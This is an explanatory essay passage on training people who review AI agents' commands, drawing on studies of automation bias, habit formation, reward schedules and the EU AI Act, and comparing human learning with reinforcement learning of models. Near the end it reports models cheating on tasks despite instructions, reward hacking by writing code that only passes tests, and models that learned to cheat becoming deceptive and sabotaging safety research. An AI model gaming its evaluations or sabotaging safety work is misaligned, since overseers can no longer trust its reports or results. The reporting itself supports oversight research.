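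Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list was in effect a checking procedure tailored to each question, but it did not help. Freelancers who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who did not. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the list made performance slightly worse (72% compared with 74%). In the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer, the list made no clear difference.

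People who had the list also moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than the others did, but no less towards its wrong ones. The quality of the list may explain this, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. A procedure written by a specialist might do better.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The bonus did not remove this effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a person confirms may seem to support the conclusion. Alternatively, the decisive facts may have been harder to find than the incidental ones.

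Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. Their average was also 73%, but their results varied far more. Two scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it is consistent with the AI's answers pulling most people towards its own score of 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. If so, a strong reviewer should form her own view before reading the AI's, as in cognitive forcing.

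It is less clear what the two best researchers did that others could learn. The team trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of their research and had it produce similar records for new questions. Its answers were no better than when the team asked it the questions directly.

### Training people to find security flaws in code

Reviewing code is a more definite task than answering questions about law or Lojban, but here too instructions have helped more than procedures. In a 2022 online experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, developers who were asked to look for security problems while reviewing a code change were much more likely to find the vulnerability than developers who were not asked. Adding a security checklist brought no clear further benefit.

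The instruction improved the review that immediately followed it. It told developers what to look for in code they were about to read, which is more specific than a general warning that code can be insecure. Reviewers might stop noticing a standing instruction, as they do with a prompt that never changes. An employer also can't ask reviewers to look especially hard for every possible problem at once.

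The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a general warning too, and they still missed most of the silent defects. Villamarín Salomón's email training, which taught specific clues, had better results. The messages came from a small set of situations, and the clues were enough to judge each message. A checklist for shell commands might work equally well for a few recurring dangers, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar server, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether a change to an unfamiliar program has introduced a flaw.

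### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the system. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the article more broadly, as a demand for human oversight that limits the amplification of users' biases and keeps people aware of the decisions made. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

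These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force that month, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete files, so Article 14 will not cover most of the people who review agents' commands.

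Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely. As adopted in 2024, it required all AI providers and organisations using AI to take measures to give staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, and it took effect in February 2025. In the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring itself and national governments to encourage such measures. Employers should therefore check the amended article before relying on earlier guidance.

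There is little experimental evidence that knowing an AI can be wrong is enough to keep reviewers from accepting its errors. Bahner et al. and Recchia et al. warned all their participants that the system could be wrong, and many still accepted its errors. Neither study had an unwarned group for comparison, so the results don't rule out that the warnings helped.

The Act's demand for competence is closer to what the evidence supports than its demand for awareness. An employer could meet the demand for awareness on paper with a half-hour course and a certificate. It would learn much more from overseers' decisions on planted cases, some with wrong AI outputs and some with correct ones.

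### When the reviewer can't recognise the error

A reviewer can catch an error only if she looks at it and recognises it:

catch rate = share of errors she checks × share she recognises when she checks

Suppose a beginner checks 50% of an agent's errors and recognises 20% of those she checks, so she catches 10% overall. Training that makes her check everything would raise this only to 20%. An expert who recognises 80% of the errors he checks would go from 40% to 80% with the same training. Vigilance training therefore helps experts more than beginners. This may be why advanced Python programmers did so much better than beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, although everyone had received the same warning.

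In the spacecraft experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had seen all the evidence. They may not have understood the readings, or they may have trusted the aid more than their own interpretation. More practice in looking at the readings would not have helped them, though more practice in interpreting them might have.

People can partly make up for missing knowledge with research. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study began with little better than even odds on the correct answer, and the ten who worked without AI reached 73% by searching the web. But each question took about 20 minutes, and at that rate a reviewer with 50 prompts a day would need almost 17 hours to check them.

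For most prompts, then, an employer has to match the reviewer to the work. Someone who doesn't know how a database handles deletions should not be the only person approving them, however carefully she reads. She can still learn to recognise when a command is beyond her and pass it to a colleague who knows the system. Practice sessions could include such cases and count escalation as the right answer. They would also need cases she can judge herself, because a reviewer who escalates everything just passes the approval fatigue on to her colleagues.

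## How long do trained habits last?

A simple check can become a habit within weeks or months, though some people need most of a year. The benefit often shrinks once monitoring or reminders stop, and a reviewer can keep performing a check long after she has stopped paying attention to what it shows. The evidence comes mainly from exercise, hand washing, phishing and checklists, so it is only a rough guide to how long reviewers of AI agents would keep up a routine.

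### From intention to cue

Just after a practice session, a reviewer reads a folder's path deliberately. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) explains how repetition makes such actions automatic. Each time someone performs an action in the same setting and is rewarded, the link in memory between the setting and the action grows a little stronger. Eventually, the setting alone brings the action to mind, and the person does it without deciding to.

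In one study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. Similar people ate little of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a meeting room.

This independence from motive could help security. According to Wood and Rünger, people rely more on their habits when they are stressed or distracted, so a reviewer with a habit of checking the path might still do so in those conditions. But approving is also a habit, and she has practised it far more. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and changes course only when he reaches the barrier. Similarly, a developer who knows that today's project is a live database may still press the approve key out of habit.

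Not everything people repeat becomes a habit. Wood and Rünger describe experiments in which people who planned their choices by weighing the value and likelihood of each outcome were less likely to form habits. Deciding whether a deletion is justified is this kind of choice, so it may stay deliberate even after much practice. The psychologist Benjamin Gardner distinguishes starting an action out of habit from performing it out of habit. Someone may set off for work by bicycle without thinking and still ride attentively. A reviewer could start a check automatically and then think about what she sees.

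### How researchers measure automaticity

Most studies measure habits with questionnaires. In the Self-Report Habit Index, people rate how far they agree with 12 statements, such as that they do something "without thinking". Other researchers multiply how often people do something by how stable the setting is, or time how quickly a cue brings the action to mind.

A stricter laboratory test reduces the value of the reward, and if people continue anyway, habit probably controls the behaviour. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, warn that this result is well established in rats but has been hard to reproduce in people. They also question whether people can report accurately on things they do without noticing. In one study of 27 people, scores on a questionnaire about problem phone use did not correlate with how often they checked their phones,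 as recorded by an app.

Software could record how regularly a reviewer opens long commands to the end, but not whether she does so automatically.

### Weeks for some people, most of a year for others

The popular figure of 21 days comes from a self-help book, Maxwell Maltz's *Psycho-Cybernetics*. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, tried to measure the time properly. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy behaviour and do it once a day for 84 days after the same everyday event. One person might eat fruit with lunch, and another run for 15 minutes before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the behaviour felt, on a scale from 0 to 42, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

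automaticity on day x = a − b × e^(−cx)

Here a is the level at which the ratings stop rising, b is the distance from the starting point to that level, and c is the speed of the climb. The median values were 35, 30 and 0.042. With these values, half of the climb takes about 17 days, and reaching 95% of the final level takes:

ln(20 × 30 ÷ 35) ÷ 0.042 ≈ 68 days

The median time was 66 days, but individual times ranged from 18 to 254. At least a quarter were longer than the study, so the researchers had to extrapolate them. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Many of the others had performed the behaviour less regularly, so the median describes people who largely succeeded.

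Missing a single day did little harm. Automaticity fell by 0.29 points on average and rose again once the person resumed. Lally and colleagues contrast this with an earlier exercise study, in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to continue. Skipping one check probably won't weaken a reviewer's habit for long, but a reviewer returning from a two-week holiday may need a reminder.

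*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four measured how long a habit took to form, and 11 had a high risk of bias. The table combines results from three of those four studies and a much larger study of gym visits and hand washing.

| Behaviour | Sign that a habit had formed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eating, drinking or exercise of the person's choice | 95% of the final level of self-rated automaticity | Median 66 days (18 to 254) |
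| Healthy eating | A set score for automaticity | Median 59 days (4 to 335) |
| Stretching in the morning | Self-rated automaticity | Mean 106 days |
| Stretching in the evening | Self-rated automaticity | Mean 154 days |
| Going to the gym | Visits became highly predictable | About six months on average |
| Washing hands in hospital | Washing became highly predictable | A few weeks on average |

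In the study of healthy eating, only 23% of participants reached the set score. Singh and colleagues conclude that people should allow two to five months for a health habit to form. They also pooled 12 studies and found that habit scores rose by an average of 0.69 standard deviations during the programmes (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.88). However, results varied widely between studies, and about a third of the 20 studies they reviewed had no control group, so some of the increase might have happened without the programmes.

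The last two rows come from *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), in which Anastasia Buyalskaya and her co-authors used records of behaviour instead of questionnaires. Gym members swiped a card on arrival, and badges recorded whether hospital staff cleaned their hands when entering or leaving a room. For each person, the researchers trained a model to predict the behaviour from its context, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They counted the habit as formed once the person's behaviour was about as predictable as it would get.

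Hand washing became a habit in fewer days than going to the gym, but not necessarily after fewer repetitions. The original data included about 40 million records from 5,246 hospital workers, or roughly 7,600 each. Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports that the study followed workers for nearly 100 shifts, which suggests around 75 opportunities to wash their hands per shift. Someone who goes to the gym twice a week makes about 50 visits in six months, fewer than the opportunities a hospital worker has in one shift.

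The few weeks may also partly reflect how long staff took to get used to the badges. Many had presumably washed their hands for years, and the researchers assumed that introducing the badges made them rebuild the habit. The prediction models also left out workers who washed at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of opportunities, because the method works poorly on such lopsided records. This excluded the most reliable hand washers, who probably had the strongest habits.

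A developer who sees 50 approval prompts a day gets nearly as much repetition as a hospital worker, but most of it strengthens the habit of approving. If two of the 50 prompts involve a deletion, she practises approving 25 times for every time she practises checking a path. Employers should therefore not expect a check that applies only to rare actions to become automatic in a few weeks.

### Planning the response in advance

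People can plan a response to a cue before the response becomes a habit. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called a plan of the form "if X appears, I do Y" an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of many experiments and found that people who made these plans reached their goals more often than people who had only set the goal. The usual explanation is that the plan makes the cue easier to notice and ties a response to it, so people don't have to decide what to do when the cue appears.

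For an approval prompt, a reviewer might write:

*If the agent asks to delete something, I read the path to its end and name the folder before I touch a key.*

The cue is the type of action, which she can recognise at a glance. "If the command looks dangerous" would be a poor cue because she would have to judge the command before the plan could help her. "If a prompt appears, I will be careful" is also a poor plan, because prompts appear 50 times a day and "be careful" doesn't specify an action. She could write a second plan for commands that send data out, in which she finds the server's name and says which part of the task needs it, but a dozen such plans would be hard to remember.

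Tying the check to the type of action also avoids a conflict with the redesigned prompts described earlier. A changing appearance slows habituation, but habits need a stable cue. When Los Angeles County merged its polling places, turnout at the polls fell, and postal votes only partly made up for the drop. Longer journeys could explain some of it, and so could losing a familiar place that had prompted people to vote. A software update that moved or recoloured the approval box might disrupt a checking habit that depended on the box's appearance. The program could vary the layout while always using the same words for the type of action, such as "deletes files".

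A stable cue may matter more for reading shell commands than for simpler routines, because almost everyone finds shell commands complicated to read. *Habits, Quick and Easy* reports a survey in which people who found hand washing complicated did it more automatically if they always did it in the same context. The context mattered less for people who found hand washing simple, though the survey shows only a correlation.

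Plans depend on conscious motivation in a way that habits don't. Wood and Rünger note that implementation intentions affect behaviour mainly when they agree with what the person consciously wants. A developer whose priority is to finish by six may remember her plan and still ignore it. The plan can help her through the first weeks, while repetition builds the habit, but only if she wants it to work.

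### When monitoring and reminders stop

Repeating a routine under supervision is not always enough to make people keep it up afterward. Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals that introduced electronic monitoring of individual staff and later withdrew it. Hand washing increased under monitoring, then fell below its original level after the monitoring stopped.

Ordinary extinction would explain a return to the old level but not a fall below it. Monitoring may have weakened the staff's own wish to protect patients, as payment may weaken people's interest in a task. Alternatively, hospitals that dropped monitoring may also have neglected hygiene in other ways. The hospitals did not withdraw monitoring at random, so both explanations remain possible.

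The result also changes how we should read the estimate of a few weeks in Buyalskaya and colleagues' study, because their records cover people who wore badges throughout. Behaviour that is predictable under monitoring may depend on the monitoring, and the badge itself may be part of the cue. An employer who logs how long reviewers spend on each command should expect the same problem. To find out whether a habit has formed, the employer would have to stop the logging for a random subset of reviewers and compare how they and the others perform on planted cases.

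Habits built with rewards can last after the rewards end. Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits* describes an experiment in Indian villages in which small early rewards for hand washing had lasting results. Families have the same sink and mealtimes to remind them to wash, and their children's health gives them a reason to continue. A developer who checks commands carefully doesn't see a similar benefit, because the harm she prevents never happens.

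People also forget what they learn in training over time. Benjamin Reinheimer and colleagues (2020) gave employees of a German public authority a course on recognising phishing and tested them at intervals. After several months, the employees still did better than before the course, but at a later test the improvement was no longer reliable. The researchers then tried different reminders, of which a video and a set of interactive examples worked best. Their benefit also lasted for months.

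The employees in this study knew they were judging emails, so the tests measured whether they could recognise phishing when asked. They might have kept that skill and still not used it on a busy morning. This may help explain why employees in the large phishing trials kept clicking after training. A good score on a refresher test likewise doesn't prove that a reviewer checks real commands.

How often to hold refreshers depends on how fast the benefit fades, which a team can measure with planted cases. Suppose training raises the catch rate by 30 percentage points, half of the gain disappears every three months, and each refresher restores all of it. The average gain over a year would then be:

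| Refreshers | Average gain in catch rate |
|---|---|
| Every six months | 16 points |
| Every three months | 22 points |
| Every month | 27 points |

Going from two refreshers a year to four adds about as much benefit as going from four to twelve. Short, fairly frequent sessions therefore make sense, but there is little reason to hold them weekly unless people forget much faster than this.

### Why occasional rewards can outlast regular ones

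An employer who can't reward checking forever might phase out the rewards so gradually that reviewers keep checking. The idea rests on a well-known finding in learning research called the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. Animals rewarded for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. People can show the effect too. When Donald Lewis and Carl Duncan had students play a rigged slot machine, those it had paid less often generally played longer after it stopped paying.

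The main explanation is that the end of praise is harder to notice when praise was only occasional. A reviewer praised for every correct check knows something has changed the first time a correct check gets no praise. If she was praised at random for a share p of her correct checks, the chance of n in a row going unpraised while the programme is still running is (1 − p)^n. Suppose she concludes that the programme has ended when that chance drops below 5%.

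| Share of checks that earn praise | Silent checks before she notices | Time at 50 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | Immediately |
| 1 in 3 | 8 | About an hour |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 334 | About 1,000 | About 20 working days |

On this account, giving praise only occasionally does little to prolong the habit after the programme ends. For reviewers to take a month to notice the end, praise would have to be so rare that it would hardly have encouraged anyone in the first place. Unlike rats in lever-pressing experiments, reviewers also talk to each other and read company announcements, so they can learn that a bonus has ended before they miss a payment.

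The effect has other explanations. Abram Amsel proposed that animals learn to keep going despite frustration because a reward has often followed a disappointment. E. J. Capaldi thought that they remember a run of unrewarded attempts and learn to treat it as a sign that a reward is due. Either process could keep a reviewer checking for longer than the table suggests. But the effect is less dependable when the same person experiences both reward schedules, and John Nevin argued that in some kinds of experiment, behaviour with a richer history of reward is harder to disrupt. Villamarín Salomón had good reason to switch his participants to less frequent rewards, but he never stopped the rewards altogether, so he couldn't observe whether the switch helped.

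The timing of rewards may matter as much as their frequency. Wood and Rünger report that animals form habits most readily on interval schedules, in which a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. Working faster doesn't bring more rewards, so the animal has less chance to learn that its behaviour produces them, and the cue comes to trigger the behaviour instead. One planted case a day is closer to this arrangement than praise for every third correct answer. It is uncertain whether it would have the same effect on a professional who knows exactly why she was praised.

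### When checking becomes an empty gesture

Even if the training works and, after a year, the reviewer looks at the end of every path without being told, she may no longer notice what is there. In 1988, a Delta Air Lines jet crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth because its flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed, were not extended. The crew had read the checklist, and one of the pilots had answered the flaps item with the reply for extended flaps.

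Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener, who studied how airline crews use checklists, found that pilots could answer checklist items from expectation because the items were nearly always as they should be. They recommended that pilots state the actual setting instead of saying "set" or "checked", and touch or point to the control. On the Dallas flight, the pilot did state a setting, but it was the usual one, so he could say it without looking.

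Studies of surgical checklists give a similar reason for caution. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues found fewer deaths and complications after hospitals in several countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. When Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to adopt such checklists, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in either, although hospitals reported using them in almost every operation. Staff may have ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. The first study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed to its result.

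Research on habit gives a reason to expect that reviewers will carry out checks without paying much attention. Wood and Rünger describe a study in which people with a strong habit of driving or cycling looked at less information when choosing how to travel, and concentrated on information about their usual choice. Drawing their attention to the decision led to more varied choices for a while, but then the old preference returned. The effect of a banner that tells reviewers to think before they approve may fade in the same way.

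An employer who measures only whether reviewers read commands to the end can miss this loss. In an invented example, a reviewer reads 80% of planted dangerous commands to the end after a month of training and recognises 75% of those she reads, so she catches 60%. After ten months she reads 95% to the end but recognises only 20% of those, so she catches 19%. A log of her reading would show improvement even though her catch rate had fallen by about two thirds.

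An approval is useful to the company only if it makes danger less likely. The share of dangerous actions among those she approves is:

D × (1 − catch rate) ÷ [D × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − D) × (1 − false-block rate)]

where D is the share of all prompts that are dangerous. If D is 1 in 500, the steady reviewer from the earlier example lowers the share to about 1 in 2,250. Anthropic's testers, with an assumed false-block rate of 3%, would lower it only to about 1 in 560. A reviewer who performs every step and never refuses anything leaves it at 1 in 500, and her signature may make everyone else less careful.

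A check's answer should change from one prompt to the next and be available only on the screen, so that the check stays informative. "Did you read the path?" always has the same answer, whereas the answer to "Which folder will this delete?" changes, so the reviewer can't recite it from memory as the pilot could. Retyping the decisive detail has the same advantage, but some of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' participants still installed the software after retyping a false publisher's name. The reviewer should therefore also have to compare what she has read with, for example, the list of folders she expected the task to affect.

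The check also has to turn up an error now and then. A pilot who has never found the flaps in the wrong position has little reason to look hard, and neither does a reviewer who has never found a wrong path. Employers can plant errors for reviewers to find, provided that some of the wrong paths are nearly right. If reviewers still carry out the check but no longer find the planted errors, more repetition would only strengthen the habit of doing it without looking. The employer should then change the question, or drop it for actions that software can check and keep it for the few that need a person's judgement.

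## How does human learning differ from the reward training of AI models?

People and AI models both do more of what has earned rewards, but they differ in most other ways that matter for training. A model stops learning when its developers stop training it, while a reviewer keeps learning at work, including things her employer doesn't want her to learn. She can change her behaviour as soon as someone tells her a rule, and she forms her own view of why her employer is rewarding her. A method's success on models is therefore weak evidence about how to train reviewers. The two kinds of learning can still affect each other, because developers may use reviewers' approvals to train the next model.

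### One correct refusal, worked through for both

According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an action followed by a reward becomes more likely. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns from each experience. Its simplest form is:

change in V = α × (R − V)

V is the reward the learner expects, R is the reward that arrives, and the difference R − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the expectation. The full rule adds up the expectations from every cue present.

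Suppose a reviewer refuses a planted dangerous command and her employer praises her. If we count the praise as 1, her earlier expectation as 0.2 and her learning rate as 0.1, the change is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08

Her expectation rises from 0.20 to 0.28. As it approaches 1 over many praised refusals, the error shrinks and praise changes her expectation less. The rule describes only what she expects. To predict what she does, we need another assumption, for example that she refuses more often when she expects more from refusing.

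Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning (RL) adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The basic policy-gradient update changes the probability of an action directly:

change in θ = η × (R − b) × slope of ln p

Here θ is a weight, η is the learning rate, and R is the score from a grader, the person or program that judges the output. The baseline b is usually an average score, p is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope shows which way to move the weight to make that action more likely, and how strongly the weight affects the action's probability.

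A toy model with a single weight refuses a dangerous command with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)). For a refusal, the slope works out as 1 − p. If the model refuses 20% of the time, θ is −1.39. With a score of 1, a baseline of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5, the change is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32

The weight rises to −1.07, which raises the chance of refusing from 20% to about 26%. A real language model has billions of weights and builds each answer from many word fragments, so for each weight, training adds up the slopes from all the fragments.

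In both examples the reward was 0.8 above the expected level. That difference changed the reviewer's expectation, whereas in the model it changed the probability of an action. The model's update would have been the same whether or not anything inside the model represented a reward.

### The dopamine finding

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used recordings from monkeys to connect prediction errors to neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Unexpected juice made these neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst after the signal and responded little to the juice itself. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

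The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain why the burst moved to the signal, because it doesn't track time within a trial. Temporal-difference learning, a related rule, also takes the future into account. In the version that *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) sets out, the error is:

prediction error = reward now + value of the next step − value of the current step

A cue that predicts juice raises the expected value of what comes next, so it produces a prediction error before any juice arrives. *Of goals and habits* (2013) reports that later brain imaging found similar error signals in people.

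The monkey recordings don't show that dopamine is pleasure, that all learning works this way, or that praising a developer for refusing a shell command has the same effect as giving juice to a thirsty monkey. Recordings alone also can't show that the bursts caused the learning. Other work suggests that dopamine does more than reinforce rewarded actions. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, raised people's dopamine levels and found that they relied more on planning.

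### Habit and planning in the same person

A person can choose an action because it was rewarded before, which psychologists call model-free choice, or because she has worked out where it will lead, which they call model-based choice. The "model" here is her mental map of the task, not an AI model. Habitual control is usually thought to be model-free, while goal-directed control depends on knowing what an action leads to and wanting that result.

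In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates the two. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. In each trial, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. A usually (70% of the time) led to one coloured screen, and B usually led to the other. On that screen, they chose again and sometimes won money.

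The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the screen that normally follows B, and wins. She will choose A again if she just repeats a choice that won, but she will switch to B if she uses what she knows about the task, because B leads to the winning screen more often.

People used both strategies, with median weights of 61% for model-free learning and 39% for model-based planning in a model that combined the two, though individuals varied. When Daw and colleagues scanned the participants' brains, they found that activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine signals, also reflected a mixture. They had expected it to follow model-free prediction errors alone. People whose choices involved more planning also showed more planning in this signal. The scanner measures blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so the result doesn't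 show what individual dopamine cells were doing. But it makes a strict division between a habit system that learns from rewards and a separate planning system harder to defend.

A reviewer's past approvals and present reasoning can both affect a single decision. She may lean towards approving a deletion because the last hundred went well, but still stop because she knows that this folder holds the only backup. Rewards mainly change her leaning towards approval, while an explanation can change her reasoning.

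### Five failed attempts to create a habit

If repetition shifts control from planning to habit, a heavily practised response should continue after its purpose has gone. Researchers test this with outcome devaluation, which takes away the value of a reward. Heavily trained rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce the same effect of longer training in people. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the left or right wrist. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to that side.

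The students' responses to the harmless signal fell by 74% on average, while their responses to the other signal barely changed. More practice did not make them significantly less flexible. In a version with loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal, responses to the harmless signal fell by 79%, and longer training again had no reliable effect. A game with coins also did not show that more practice reduces flexibility, and neither did two attempts to repeat the one earlier experiment that had shown it.

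These results suggest that 50 approvals a day won't necessarily turn a thoughtful decision into a reflex. But they don't show that people lack habits, since even the longest training was brief compared with months of work. A reviewer could make more than 99 approvals in two days. The students also had a clear instruction and little to distract them when the test began.

More recent experiments have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game and found that longer training made players slower to adapt when a reward lost its value. However, more engaged players were more likely to stay flexible, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that brings out inflexible responses within about an hour. The first version of the task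 excluded roughly half the participants and a later one about 30%, and nobody has yet shown that the task measures everyday habits.

Devaluation experiments are more relevant to reviewing than questionnaires about automaticity are, because they test whether people adapt when the situation changes. A team could run a similar test by telling reviewers that a folder once safe to delete now contains customer data. Reviewers who kept approving its deletion would have a problem that more practice at the same routine could make worse.

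### A rule can override experience

The students changed their behaviour after one announcement, before they had experienced any trials under the new conditions. An employer can change reviewers' behaviour in the same way by announcing, "From today, nobody approves a deletion in the billing folder." Reward training alone would need examples, and many of them if the reviewer rarely refused deletions at the start.

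People who follow a rule can also stop noticing what their actions achieve. In 1982, Charles Catania, Byron Matthews and Eliot Shimoff had students press two buttons for points. Pressing fast earned more points on one button but made little difference on the other. The students periodically wrote down how they thought they could earn points, and the researchers gradually steered some of them towards a chosen answer, such as "press slowly", by awarding points for their guesses. These students tended to press as they had written, even when doing the opposite would have earned more points. When the researchers instead told students what to write, the students' pressing did not consistently match their words.

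In related experiments, direct instructions about how fast to press also made people slow to notice when the reward schedule changed. Reviewers may likewise keep relying on a rule that is no longer true. A developer who has concluded that "the agent never touches production" may discount signs that it now does. She may hold to that rule more firmly if she worked it out herself than if she read it in a manual. Trainers should therefore tell reviewers when a rule stops applying, and some planted cases should break the rules reviewers favour.

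Language models also respond to instructions immediately, without any change to their weights, so they differ less from people than a simpler learning program would. But an instruction may not overcome behaviour that training has reinforced. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a task on which a model often cheated. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had likely intended. These differences are small enough that they may be due to chance, but neither change to the prompt stopped the cheating.

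### Learning that continues after training

*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes agents whose training has ended from "continual learners like ourselves", who act and learn at the same time. After release, most language models run on fixed weights unless developers update them. A model can still behave differently late in a long session because the earlier messages are part of its input, but a new session starts from the same weights.

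A reviewer, by contrast, keeps learning after her training course ends. She sees thousands of harmless prompts, and each approval gets the work moving again, which reinforces the habit of approving. Extinction weakens the checks that nobody praises any more, and habituation weakens her response to the prompts. In Anthropic's controlled study, human testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the automatic classifier's catch rate stayed flat.

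Employers can't prevent this with better initial training, because reviewers keep learning on the job. They have to provide feedback and planted cases for as long as the reviewing continues. An AI model won't drift through its own experience, but it also won't correct a bad lesson unless someone notices and retrains it.

Continual learning has advantages too. A reviewer who finds out that an approval leaked a password may never approve a similar command again. A model with fixed weights could repeat the mistake in every new session until its developers or users gave it new information.

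### A number for a model, a reason for a person

For a model, a reward is a number in an update. In the worked example, we could multiply the score and baseline by ten and divide the learning rate by ten:

0.05 × (10 − 2) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32

In basic policy-gradient training, a model learns the same thing if its rewards are multiplied by ten and its learning rate is divided by ten. Raising a human reviewer's bonus from $0.70 to $7 might well change its effect on her, and no one can offset that by adjusting her learning rate. If she doesn't care about the bonus, or resents it, it may have no effect.

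A reviewer also asks why she received a reward. If a manager who understands the command she reviewed praises her, she learns that she made a good decision, but the same words from a pop-up may look like a trick to make her work harder. In Villamarín Salomón's experiment, the people who objected to losing access to their email were judging whether the penalty was fair as well as how it affected them. This is also why payment can weaken a person's own wish to be careful.

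The basic model update contains nothing like a judgement of fairness, but the reward number isn't all that matters when developers train a model. Rogero describes research at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. These side effects were smaller when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, even though cheating still earned the reward. This technique, called inoculation prompting, has gaps, and researchers don't fully understand why it works. It does show that the same reward can teach a model different things in different contexts, which partly resembles how people learn.

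### Copies, resets and millions of attempts

Developers can save a model, train two copies differently and compare them, or discard a failed version and restart from the saved one. Researchers can't copy or reset a human reviewer. In the email experiments, they couldn't return participants to their original state to find out how much of their improvement came from practice. Studies of people therefore need control groups, and usually many participants.

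A human reviewer also gets far fewer attempts than a model. At the toy model's learning rate, raising the chance of refusal from 20% to 50% takes about 13 dangerous prompts on average. A developer can generate those in moments, and millions more if necessary. In the earlier example, a reviewer meets a dangerous prompt about once every ten working days, so meeting 13 would take about 130 working days. Even then, she would learn from them only if someone told her which refusals were right.

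The number 13 depends on an invented learning rate, and a person may learn from one well-explained example what a model learns from hundreds. But for both, basic reward training can strengthen only actions that the learner tries. If a model almost never refuses, its developers have few refusals to reward, so they run more attempts. An employer can't do that with a reviewer, and would do better to explain the danger and demonstrate a refusal first.

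The two rules also give different results when only one success in three earns a reward. In the toy model, the average update is a third as large, so learning takes roughly three times as long and is less steady. Once training ends, the schedule has no further effect on the weights. Even if training continued with every score at zero, a baseline of zero would leave the weights unchanged:

0.5 × (0 − 0) × (1 − p) = 0

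In people, occasional rewards often make a behaviour last longer after the rewards stop. The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite, so here it is wrong even for living learners. Suppose a reviewer has a learning rate of 0.1 and keeps checking until her expectation of praise falls below 0.2. If she was always praised, her expectation starts at 1 and she gives up after 16 unpraised checks. If she was praised a third of the time, it starts at about 0.33 and she gives up after 5. An employer can't rely on either equation to choose a schedule for praise.

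### Learning the measure instead of the aim

Both people and models can learn to raise a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. A reviewer paid to open long commands in full can scroll through them without reading. An AI model rewarded for passing tests can write code that does nothing except pass the tests, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

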